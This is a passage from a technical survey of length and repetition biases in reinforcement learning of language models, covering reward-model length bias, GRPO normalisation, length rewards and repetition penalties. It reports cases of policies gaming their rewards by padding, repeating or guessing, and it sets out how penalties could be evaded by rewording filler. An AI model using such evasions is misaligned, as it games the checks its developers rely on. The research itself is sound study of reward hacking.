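People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model favours the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, so ODIN still favours it more often than people did. One possible reason is that the extra loss measures the correlation between reward and length across a batch of answers to different prompts. That correlation can vanish while the model still prefers the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

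Policies trained with ODIN nevertheless outperformed those trained on the ordinary reward model. The researchers compared policies only at similar average lengths, so that a judge's preference for long text could not decide the result. With GPT-4 as judge, ODIN's policies won at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, under both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. Eight students who rated answers to 60 prompts per comparison also preferred ODIN's answers. Adding a length penalty to the ordinary reward improved results by less than ODIN did, though the researchers ran fewer experiments with the penalty.

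These experiments used reward models of about 7 billion parameters. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bias with a much larger one. The researchers, at Tencent, built a reward model on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to score responses to open-ended prompts on a scale from −5 to 5. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write its reasoning in one marked block and its answer in another. With no length penalty, answers to general prompts grew rapidly during training while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The policy had learned to raise its score by writing longer answers, which did not require longer reasoning.

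Zeng and colleagues' remedy includes a penalty that starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum at 2,048. A second penalty applies to answers of more than 1,024 tokens. With both in place, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers ended up shorter than without the penalties. But a policy can also reduce the first penalty by writing more reasoning, useful or not. When the team trained on general prompts alone, with the penalties on, both the reasoning and the answers lengthened abruptly after about 50 steps. They judged this to be padding without substantive reasoning and stopped the run at around step 150. Adding mathematics and science problems with checkable answers made the growth gradual. The penalties therefore depended on a second, more reliable reward to keep the reasoning useful. The evidence comes from a single reward model, so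 it shows that the bias can survive a tenfold increase in size but doesn't show how common the bias now is.

### A metric that gives credit for extra words

A reward can favour length even when no one's preferences are involved. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a video clip, without a fixed vocabulary. Two annotators might write "happy" and "joyful" for the same face, so the standard metric merges such words before comparing lists. It reduces each word to a base form, replaces synonyms with a single word, then merges the list further using an emotion wheel, a diagram that groups specific emotions under broader ones. The score is the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of listed groups that are correct) with recall (the share of correct groups that the model listed), averaged over five wheels.

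The researchers used this metric as the reward, and the model began to write long lists full of redundant emotion words. They trace this to the merging. Once the model has listed "happy", adding "joyful" and "cheerful" costs nothing, because all three count as one group. A word from a new group can cost something, but the odds favour guessing. Suppose the true emotions fall into two groups and the model has named one of them:

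- With one correct group listed, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.
- If the model adds a second group and it is correct, F1 rises to 1.
- If the second group is wrong, precision and recall are both 0.5 and F1 falls to 0.5.

A correct guess adds 0.33 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.17, so guessing raises the expected reward whenever the guess has more than about a one-in-three chance of being right. A user reading the list cannot tell which emotions the model guessed and which it had good evidence for.

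Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the score by a factor below 1 when the model lists more words, n, than there are true labels, m:

| Words listed (true labels) | P_1 = 1/(n − m + 1) | P_2 = m/n | P_3 = log m / log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (3) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 (3) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 (3) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 (1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The researchers describe P_1 as the strictest and P_3 as the loosest, which is correct for clips with several labels. When a clip has only one true label, however, log m is zero, so P_3 reduces the score to zero as soon as the model lists a second word. If every sampled list for such a clip has two or more words, the policy gets no accuracy signal from it.

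All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty, 67.60 with P_1, 67.79 with P_2 and 68.05 with P_3, but P_1 also caused the reward to deteriorate. Over three runs each, P_2 and P_3 averaged 68.05 and 68.00, so the choice between them made no measurable difference. Supervised training on the same data had reached only 62.84, so the model kept most of the gain from reinforcement learning under every penalty. The small loss is hard to interpret because the test uses the same metric as the reward and gives the same credit for guesses.

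The penalties also bias the policy towards omitting a true emotion rather than adding a wrong one. For a clip with three true emotions in three separate groups, a list of all three plus one wrong word has an F1 of 0.86, which even P_3 cuts to 0.68. A list that omits one true emotion and adds nothing wrong has an F1 of 0.80 and no penalty. That preference may be right for a summary, but a developer who wanted every emotion reported would need a different penalty, or a metric that penalised synonyms directly.

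### How the GRPO loss favours long wrong answers

With a perfect grader and a fair metric, the training algorithm can still introduce a preference for length. In the original form of GRPO, each response's contribution is an average over its own tokens. Leaving out the clipping, the objective is

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t A_i · ratio_{i,t}

Here L_i is the number of tokens in response *i*, A_i is its advantage, and the ratio compares the new and old probabilities of token *t*. Each token of the response therefore receives a weight of

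A_i / (G · L_i)

If a 100-token wrong answer and a 1,000-token wrong answer have the same negative advantage, training pushes down each token of the longer one a tenth as hard. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to this bias.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To penalise a bad response correctly, the algorithm has to multiply that whole sum by the advantage. Dividing by L_i has the same effect as giving the 1,000-token answer a tenth of its proper advantage, even though its token weights add up to the same total as the shorter answer's.

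Take a group of four responses with one correct answer. As before, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The table compares the weight per token under the original averaging with the weight when the algorithm averages once over all 2,000 tokens in the group, in units of 0.0001:

| Response | Average within each response | Average over the group's tokens |
|---|---|---|
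| Correct, 400 tokens | +10.8 | +8.7 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −14.4 | −2.9 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1.4 | −2.9 |

Under the original averaging, short wrong answers lose probability faster than long ones. Among correct answers, the averaging favours short ones, since they get a larger boost per token. The bias therefore shortens responses to problems the policy usually solves and lengthens responses to problems it usually fails. If a training set contains mostly hard problems, the average response length can rise without the reasoning improving.

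Reasoning models write longer responses when they are wrong. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) measured three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On a set of 500 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,295 tokens when it was right and 14,442 when it was wrong. This pattern fits the bias but does not establish it, because harder problems also need more work and produce more errors.

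Zeng and colleagues averaged over the group's tokens, which removes the difference in weight per token between long and short responses to the same prompt. Their policy's answers still grew longer, so the reward model must have been responsible in that run. A group of long responses still has less weight per token than a group of short ones, but this changes how much each prompt counts and does not push the policy towards longer responses. Dr. GRPO, which drops the length adjustment, made no clear difference to accuracy on GSM8K, but a length bias can waste tokens long before it affects accuracy.

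### Rewarding length on purpose

Some developers have deliberately rewarded longer responses. Reasoning models tend to write more as they improve, and a longer response leaves room to check a step or try another method. Chen and colleagues observed this growth without a length reward when they trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 2% to 37%, and its responses, initially about 500 tokens long, grew longer. They then asked whether encouraging longer responses would also raise accuracy.

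Their most direct attempt used the reward

R = L / L_max + C

where L_max is the longest response allowed and C is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The formula looks safe. A wrong answer can earn at most 0, and a correct answer always earns more than 1, so no amount of padding makes a wrong answer outscore a correct one. Chen and colleagues also tried learning only from questions on which correct responses were longer than wrong ones, learning only from selected pairs of long correct and short wrong responses, and excluding unfinished responses from training. All of these methods lengthened the responses, the direct reward most of all, and in every case accuracy suffered. More responses hit the length limit before giving an answer.

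Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, repeated the direct reward and found that by step 54 the limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain how this can happen even though the reward always ranks correct answers first. When every response in a group is wrong, C is the same for all of them, so the division magnifies differences in length, as it does for a length penalty when every answer is correct. Training then makes the longest wrong answer more likely, and can reinforce it nearly as strongly as it reinforces the only correct answer in another group.

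One of Chen and colleagues' methods did not reduce accuracy. It rewarded words that often accompany careful reasoning, such as "however", "wait" and "verify", up to a limit of 20. The cap limits how much reward a policy can gain by writing "wait" without reconsidering anything. Chen and colleagues conclude that length is a consequence of better reasoning, not its cause. Their results support this for the rewards they tested, but they report the comparison only as training curves.

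Xin and colleagues obtained a very different result with a reward that never checks the answer. A response earns 1 if its mathematical format is valid, plus a length reward that depends on x, the fraction of the maximum length it uses:

- For x up to 0.5, the length reward is 1 − (1 − 2x)².
- For x above 0.5, it is 1 − 2(2x − 1)².

The reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the limit. A response in the wrong format can earn no more than 0 in total. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward and tested it on three sets of competition problems:

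| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.6% |
| Correct answers | 53.0% |
| Format only | 51.6% |
| Format and length | 56.8% |

The format reward alone produced most of the gain, and about 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 steps. The starting model could already solve most of the problems but often presented its work badly. Given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 94% of the problems in one test set at least once, and none of the trained models did noticeably better. Training had mainly made an existing ability more reliable. Xin and colleagues accept that the method should do little for a model without that ability.

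The lead over the reward for correct answers is less secure than it looks in the table. More than half of it comes from AIME 2024, where the difference between 33.3% and 26.7% is two problems out of 30. The reward for format and length also scored slightly higher on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, but lower on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model (62.7% against 64.5%), a Llama model (35.7% against 38.7%) and a Mistral model (31.8% against 32.9%). The study does show that a length reward need not ruin a policy, even when no part of the reward depends on the right answer.

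The shape of the reward explains much of the difference from Chen and colleagues' result. When Xin and colleagues moved the reward's peak from half the maximum length to 40%, 60% or 80%, average accuracy stayed between 55.4% and 57.4%. When they moved it to 100%, so that longer was always better, responses quickly approached the limit and were cut off, as with the direct reward. With the peak at 10%, responses shrank throughout training and accuracy eventually declined. A developer who wants longer reasoning should therefore make the reward start falling well before the limit.

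A reward that peaks at a certain length limits how much the policy can gain from padding, but below that length every extra token still raises the reward, whether or not it adds to the argument. Xin and colleagues found that on hard problems their model sometimes switched repeatedly between lines of reasoning without finishing any of them, and that some responses reached the rewarded length by repeating phrases.

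## Repetition penalties

Developers usually respond to a policy that pads its answers with repeated phrases by adding a repetition penalty. A program cuts the response into n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and counts how many are distinct. If there are T n-grams in total and D distinct ones, the program subtracts

λ(1 − D/T)

from the reward, where λ is the penalty's weight. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, use this score to train small reasoning models, and Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, use a similar one for a medical model with 32 billion parameters.

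The sentence "We should check the answer again", written twice, has 12 words and 10 three-word runs. The second copy repeats four runs from the first, so only 6 are distinct and the score is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. If the second half instead reads "perhaps the result needs another look", all 10 runs are distinct and the score is 0. The reworded sentence adds nothing more than the duplicate did, but it receives no penalty because the score measures repeated wording rather than the lack of progress the developer wants to discourage.

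The score can also rise when a response does make progress. Suppose a policy solves x + 7 = 10 by writing x + 7 − 7 = 10 − 7 and then x = 3. Counting each number or symbol as one token, 13 of the 15 three-token runs are distinct, so the score is 0.13. If the policy then checks its answer by writing 3 + 7 = 10, the score rises to 0.20, because "+ 7 =" and "7 = 10" already appeared. The checked solution receives half the penalty of the duplicated sentence, and the reworded filler receives none.

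Because the score is a proportion, it barely changes once a loop is long. Ten copies of the six-word sentence score 0.90 and a hundred copies score 0.99, so a policy that is already looping incurs little extra penalty by continuing. New text also lowers the score without removing any repetition. Adding 12 words with no repeated runs to the duplicated sentence lowers it from 0.40 to 0.18.

### Padding under the cosine length reward

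Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, describe how a policy learned to repeat itself to earn reward. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate long chains of thought written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained it with PPO on 7,500 competition problems. The model had a context window of about 16,000 tokens, with 14,336 available for the response. When the only reward was 1 for a correct answer, the responses grew until many exceeded the context window, and accuracy fell.

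The researchers then designed a reward to control length. They wanted every correct answer to score above every wrong one, and short correct answers to score above long ones. Among wrong answers they wanted the opposite order, so that the policy would think for longer about problems it could not yet solve. Their cosine reward for a response of L tokens is

R = r_L + ½(r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

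where r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L the reward at the maximum length, L_max. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix swaps these endpoints, contrary to the paper's own definitions.) In the main experiments, the reward for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1 as length increased, and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A response that hit the limit scored −10.

| Response length | Correct | Wrong |
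|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 tokens (cut off) | −10.00 | −10.00 |

This reward made length and accuracy more stable. But with enough training, the policy began to lengthen its reasoning on hard problems by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively" less often. Yeo and colleagues counted uses of that word as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach.

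The reward values show why padding worked. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability p, and repeated text does not change p. Lengthening a response from almost nothing to just under the limit costs 1 if the answer is correct and gains 10 if it is wrong, so the expected reward changes by

10(1 − p) − p = 10 − 11p

Padding therefore increases the expected reward whenever the chance of a correct answer is below about 91%. The gain is 1.2 at 80% accuracy and 7.8 at 20%. Yeo and colleagues found that when accuracy was low during training, the reward favoured longer outputs more strongly, the policy repeated itself more, and they needed a stronger repetition penalty. They suggest adjusting the penalty's weight during the run, because a weight that is sufficient late in training may be too weak at the start.

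Adly and colleagues used the cosine reward to train Gazal-R1 and found the same exploit. The model learned to repeat phrases to increase its length reward without reasoning any better, so they too added an n-gram penalty.

### Penalising the repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues penalise individual tokens instead of using the proportion D/T. Their Algorithm 1 moves through the response one token at a time and records every run of N tokens. When a run occurs again, the algorithm assigns a penalty P to each token in the repeat. A token that belongs to several repeated runs still receives P only once. With N set to 3, the algorithm would penalise all six words in the second copy of the duplicated sentence and none in the first. The researchers set N to 40 and P to −0.05.

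They found that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than applying a single penalty to the whole response. They suggest that the policy learns more easily when the penalty shows where the repetition occurred. A penalty on the whole response also makes any sound reasoning before the loop less likely, because it lowers every token's score by the same amount.

Even a penalty on individual tokens can spread backwards, because PPO judges each token by the rewards that follow it. To limit this, Yeo and colleagues gave the two rewards separate discount factors, γ_c for correctness and γ_p for repetition. The advantage of token t is

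A_t = Σ_l (γ_c^l · c_{t+l} + γ_p^l · q_{t+l}) − V_t

where c is the cosine reward, which arrives only at the end of the response, q is the repetition penalty, and V is the critic's estimate of the total. With γ_p at 0.99, a token at the start of a long loop bears a total penalty of about 5. A token 200 places earlier bears 0.67, and one 1,000 places earlier bears almost nothing. Without the discount, a loop of 2,000 penalised tokens would subtract 100 from the return of every token before it, far more than the cosine reward could offset.

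Correctness needs the opposite treatment. A step early in a solution may be what makes the answer possible thousands of tokens later, and with γ_c at 0.99 that step would get practically no credit. The accuracy of the trained models, in per cent, reflects this:

| γ_c | γ_p | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
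| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting correctness at 0.99 left the policy worse than before reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks. The benefit of discounting the repetition penalty is less certain. A mild discount gave the best result on three benchmarks, but the 0.99 discount that the researchers used in their main comparison did better than no discount only on MATH-500.

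In that comparison, the policy trained with the repetition penalty wrote shorter reasoning and did better on the benchmarks than the policy trained on the cosine reward alone. The researchers also found that lowering γ_c made the policy write "alternatively" more often while its accuracy fell, because it too quickly abandoned approaches that did not work immediately. The word became less frequent when the policy padded its answers, so its frequency is a poor measure of good reasoning.

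### The cost to accuracy

A repetition penalty can also make a policy less accurate. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to give shorter answers, then tried adding a repetition penalty. Like Yeo and colleagues, they used n-grams, but they counted runs of three tokens instead of 40 and applied one penalty to the whole response. The penalty is the share of the response's tokens that lie in repeated runs, with a weight of 1.0. For the duplicated sentence, this share is 0.5 if the program counts only the second copy and 1 if it counts both, while the D/T formula gives 0.4. A weight chosen for one formula therefore does not carry over to the other.

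| Benchmark | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Change in points | Relative change | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.08% | 73.57% | −5.5 | −7% | −39% |
| MATH-500 | 81.05% | 73.05% | −8.0 | −10% | −7% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.56% | 17.71% | −8.9 | −33% | −14% |

Huang and colleagues report losses of about 5%, 8% and 9%, which are percentage points. In relative terms, the penalty reduced the model's correct answers on AIME by a third. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 8 points, while the model used only 7% fewer tokens.

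The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong and suggest longer runs or a lower weight. Their reward formula supports that view. They designed the length reward to give every correct answer at least 0.3 and no wrong answer more than 0. A correct answer receives the minimum when it is at least about one and a half times as long as the shortest correct answer found so far. If more than 30% of its tokens are also in repeated three-token runs, the penalty takes its score below 0, and a short wrong answer without repetition can then score higher. Mathematical reasoning could easily reach that share because it restates the same expressions from line to line.

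Lowering the weight would help in such cases, but perhaps less than the researchers expect. They sampled only two responses per question, and for a group of two, GRPO uses only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A lower weight therefore changes the update only when it changes which response scores higher.

Nie and colleagues obtained the opposite result from the same starting model. They trained it to answer questions about a supplied passage, with responses of at most 2,048 tokens and no length reward. Removing the n-gram penalty lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks, measured by word overlap with the reference answers, from 62.3 to 54.7. Without the penalty, the model tended to fall into loops, so a policy can repeat itself even without a length reward.

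Several differences could explain the disagreement. Nie and colleagues applied the penalty only above a threshold, and their questions required less algebra. They also applied it only when the final answer was right, because a wrong answer already received the lowest possible score. That rule would be a mistake with the cosine reward, since the padding Yeo and colleagues saw occurred on problems the policy was failing to solve.

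### Thresholds, longer runs and sentence similarity

A threshold exempts the small amount of repetition in ordinary writing from the penalty. With a threshold of 0.25, the checked solution of x + 7 = 10 would incur no penalty, but the duplicated sentence still would. However, the policy could repeat itself freely up to the threshold, so nearly a quarter of the runs in a long response could be copies. It could also add new filler to bring a higher repetition score under the threshold.

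Penalising only longer repeated runs avoids penalising most algebra and most of the fixed syntax of programming languages. But a policy can then avoid the penalty with fewer changes, because changing one word in every n is enough to avoid repeating a run of n words. With three-word runs, the policy has to change a third of the text. "We should verify the answer now" changes two words in six and shares no three-word run with the original sentence. With 40-token runs, a policy could write "Attempt 7: let me check the calculation again" hundreds of times, raising the number each time, and never repeat a run.

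Nie and colleagues used a separate model to check each sentence of the reasoning against the supplied passage. When the final answer was right, each supported sentence raised the reward by 1 and each unsupported sentence lowered it by 1. The policy learned to write supported sentences that added no information, so the researchers introduced a penalty that compares meaning as well as wording.

To catch restatements, the researchers use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two sentences are. For each supported sentence, the program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, it subtracts 0.2 for each sentence that has matched that earlier one so far, including the new sentence. The first restatement of a point therefore earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth and later ones 0.

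This should catch many rewordings that leave no n-gram intact, but a restatement with a similarity of 0.89 incurs no penalty. The policy could also exploit the counting rule by rewording its latest sentence each time. Every new sentence may then be most similar to the one just before it, so each earlier sentence is matched only once and the deduction stays at 0.2 however long the series becomes.

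Removing the similarity penalty lowered average accuracy from 62.3 to 61.1 and the share of answers faithful to the passage from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing the n-gram penalty lowered accuracy several times as much, so verbatim repetition appears to have been the larger problem for this model.

The table compares the variants by how their programs compute the score, not by results from training:

| Penalty | Repetition it catches | Cheapest way around it | Legitimate text it penalises |
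|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word runs | Copies, including those with one word in ten changed | Changing every third word | Algebra, fixed phrases, code syntax |
| Three-word runs above a threshold | Responses with a high share of copied wording | Staying under the threshold or adding new filler | Long derivations that restate an expression many times |
| 40-token runs | Long exact copies and tight loops | Changing one token in 40 | A block of code printed again after a small correction |
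| Sentence similarity above 0.9 | Close paraphrases | Looser paraphrases, or rewording the latest sentence each time | Parallel cases that differ only in a number |

A penalty that combines short n-gram matching with sentence similarity covers more forms of repetition than either alone, but it also penalises more kinds of legitimate text. Neither method measures whether a sentence makes progress towards the solution.

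### Whether policies learn to evade the penalty

The documented exploits all involve parts of the reward other than the repetition penalty. Yeo and colleagues' policy and Gazal-R1 repeated themselves to gain a length reward, and Nie and colleagues' policy wrote empty sentences to gain a faithfulness reward. The researchers added repetition or similarity penalties to fix these problems. Neither they nor Huang and her colleagues report a policy that learned to reword its filler to escape an n-gram penalty.

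The closest case is an episode in the training of Gazal-R1. Around step 526, with the three-word penalty in force, the model began to insert meaningless phrases and put double asterisks around nearly every word. Adly and colleagues describe this as general instability, from which the model recovered with further training, and their reward data support that reading. If a program splits text at spaces, it counts a word with asterisks as different from the same word without them, so a marked copy of a plain sentence would score 0. If the asterisks had been hiding repetition in this way, the repetition component of the reward should have improved, but it dipped sharply during this period.

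Yeo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the reward for a correct answer rose with length, from 0 to 10. The policy's reasoning grew explosively and it became less able to finish within the context window, even though a penalty on repeated 40-token runs was active. The experiment does not establish how much of the added text was filler.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that policies do not reword filler. Developers also use the repetition score to monitor training, and it falls whether a policy rewords its filler or stops padding. Researchers who track only that score, length and accuracy could easily miss the difference. The three-response example suggests that rewording is most likely on hard problems, where the policy already writes varied filler more often than it writes solutions.

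### Repetition penalties in sampling

*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) compares two standard sampling penalties with a new one. The "repetition penalty" lowers the logit of every token already in the text by a fixed amount, however often it has occurred. The "frequency penalty" lowers the logit in proportion to how often the token has occurred.

The frequency penalty fails on long reasoning because it grows each time a token is repeated. At a setting of 0.3, a token that has appeared 100 times loses 30 from its logit, which divides its odds against an unused token by about ten trillion. Several thousand tokens of reasoning contain far more than 100 spaces, full stops and common words, so the penalty effectively bans them. Ginart and colleagues show this in a response by QwQ-32B to an AIME problem. The model repeated one token until its penalty became too large, then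 switched to repeating another. The fixed penalty does not grow, but the researchers found that a setting strong enough to stop loops also suppresses tokens the model needs.

Their alternative borrows from the compression algorithm LZ77, which saves space by replacing a repeated run with a pointer to an earlier copy. Text that compresses well in this way is repetitive. Before each token is chosen, the software estimates how many bits each candidate would add to the compressed text and raises its logit by that number times a strength α. Leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate, the number of bits is

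- log₂ V for a token that is absent from the recent text, where V is the size of the vocabulary
- log₂ δ for a token that last occurred δ tokens back in that text but does not continue a repeated run
- log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(l·d)) − 1 for a token that extends a run of l tokens copied from d tokens back.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a window of 512, the values range from about −1 to 17 bits. At the researchers' setting of α = 0.15, the penalty can reduce a token's odds relative to an unused token by at most a factor of about 15. Frequent words therefore remain available however long the response gets, and a token that has left the window no longer counts as used.

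Ginart and colleagues tested the methods on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using AIME problems and graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. To find loops, they used a language-model judge and a search for any string repeated at least 20 times. At low temperatures, where the model nearly always picks its most likely token, up to about 4% of responses still contained loops under the fixed penalty. The LZ penalty reduced the rate to nearly zero without lowering benchmark scores, and it slowed generation by at most 0.55%. An LZ penalty strength of 0.1 was sometimes too low, and 0.2 was sometimes too high.

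The LZ penalty also measures copied wording, and the researchers expect it to do worse when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" written 100 times. An operator can switch it off for such a request, but can't do that with an n-gram penalty used in training.

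## Length penalties and skipped reasoning

A model can also waste tokens without repeating itself. It may reach the right answer early, then check it three times and try an unnecessary second method. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys research on this behaviour, known as overthinking, which raises costs and delays replies without consistently improving accuracy. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 took an average of 93 seconds on an H100 processor to respond to an AIME 2024 problem. The model wrote an average of 245 reasoning steps when it was right and 736 when it was wrong.

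Developers penalise the length of reasoning. A program can count tokens exactly but cannot distinguish a redundant check from a step the answer depends on, so a policy can lower the penalty by dropping either.

### A charge for every token

The plain length penalty gives a correct answer of L tokens a reward of 1 − γL and a wrong answer 0, which can encourage guessing. Suppose a policy solves a school problem 90% of the time after 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 75% of the time after 200. With γ at 0.0001, the expected reward is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 for the long response and 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735 for the short one. The short response has the higher expected reward even though it fails on 15 more problems in every hundred. With γ at 0.00005, the long response has the higher expected reward, at 0.81 compared with 0.74.

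On a harder problem, 6,000 tokens of reasoning might succeed 40% of the time and a guess 5%. At the higher weight, reasoning still has an expected reward of 0.16 after the penalty, compared with 0.05 for the guess. Guessing has the greatest advantage where a guess is nearly as accurate as a worked solution, so accuracy may fall first on easy problems.

The results of Peng and colleagues fit that pattern. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and also DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The plain penalty cut DeepScaleR's answers to GSM8K school problems from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. Its accuracy fell by only one point on the harder MATH-500 problems, but from 31.1% to 27.5% on AIME 2025. The model was not necessarily guessing, since 224 tokens are enough to write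 out every step of many school problems.

### A charge relative to other answers

A developer can avoid setting a price per token by comparing each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. The reasoning model Kimi k1.5 (2025) is an early example of this approach. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, give a correct answer the length reward

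R_length = −α(1 − e^(−αδ)) · (L − mean) / std

where δ is the number of correct answers in the group, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the lengths of those answers. Wrong answers get a length reward of zero. With α at 0.2 and eight responses per prompt, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.16 if all eight are correct and 0.07 if only two are. The formula uses the number of correct answers as a sign of how easy the problem is and presses harder on easy ones.

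That weighting has less effect than it appears to, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it whenever every answer in the group is correct. A relative penalty also keeps rewarding shorter answers, however short they already are. If every answer becomes 100 tokens shorter, the average falls by 100 too, and the shortest still gets a bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences, as it does in GRPO itself.

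The easiest way for a policy to earn a length reward is to shorten only its answers to easy problems. Wrong answers earn no length reward, so the policy can earn most of it on problems it already solves and leave its longest responses unchanged. Tan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model shortened its responses on harder problems too, by 36% on MATH-500 and 38% on AIME 2024. Its accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.4% on MATH-500 and from 49.6% to 52.7% on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO reached 55.0% on AIME 2024 using 9,913 tokens, compared with 6,580 for Tan and colleagues' model, so the shorter reasoning may have reduced accuracy somewhat on the hardest problems.

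Two additions to the reward probably helped. Tan and colleagues found that length terms could give a correct answer a negative advantage. The terms could also give a wrong answer a positive advantage if another response in its group exceeded the length limit. Tan and colleagues raise every negative advantage of a correct answer to the smallest positive advantage in the group, and cap the advantages of wrong answers at zero. For four correct answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, the advantages become +1.34, +0.45, +0.45 and +0.45, so training no longer makes the longest answer less likely because of its length.

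Tan and colleagues also treat reasoning differently after the model has found the answer. A second language model marks the first sentence that reaches the correct result, and a program counts later phrases that signal another check or method. If it finds K of them, the later reasoning tokens keep a fraction 1 − 0.5(1 − e^(−0.5K)) of the advantage. Four such phrases reduce the fraction to 0.57, and it never falls below 0.5. Training therefore still reinforces needless checks in a correct answer, though less strongly than the solution. A policy might also learn to check its work without using the listed phrases, but Tan and colleagues do not describe a case of this.

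### A target length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They end each training prompt with an instruction to think for N tokens, where N lies between 100 and 4,000, and use the reward

r = 1[correct] − α|N − L|

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.0003. If the target is 4,000 tokens, a correct 500-token answer scores −0.05, while a wrong 4,000-token answer scores 0. The easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to pad its answer to the target length.

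Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that this reward pushes the policy towards the target length even when a shorter answer would be enough, but they report no case of empty padding. Accuracy rose steadily with the requested length, so at least some of the extra tokens were useful. In one example, the model has to add 104,976 and 186,624. With a target of 512 tokens it writes 391,600 and gets the problem wrong, but with a target of 3,600 it writes the correct sum, 291,600, and gets the problem right.

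Words associated with self-correction were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512. Either more careful checking or needless checks added to fill space could explain the increase.

For users who want an upper limit, the researchers trained the model further with

r = 1[correct] · clip(α(N − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly on budget receives a reward of 0.5, a shorter correct answer receives up to 1, and a wrong answer receives 0 at any length. Padding no longer increases the reward, but guessing quickly can, as it can under a per-token penalty. If α stays at 0.0003, the incentive to shorten ends once an answer is about 1,670 tokens under budget.

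The version with an upper limit often matched the exact version with as few as half the tokens, which suggests that the exact target had made the model write more than it needed. Its average score across several benchmarks also matched that of the same starting model trained with a 4,000-token context and no length control. On AIME 2025, however, it scored 21.5%, against 25.4% for the uncontrolled model, a loss on hard problems that the average did not show. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both rewards in turn on a larger range of budgets, with about 300 training steps on the exact target and then about 100 on the maximum.

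A policy could also satisfy a length penalty by moving its reasoning to a part of the response that the program does not count. This would not help under L1's reward, which counts the whole output. Aggarwal and Welleck also found a fairly stable ratio of thinking to solution tokens across lengths. The risk is greater when a program counts only the text inside a marked reasoning block, but the work discussed here documents no case of a policy doing this.

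### A 20-character target that the model never met

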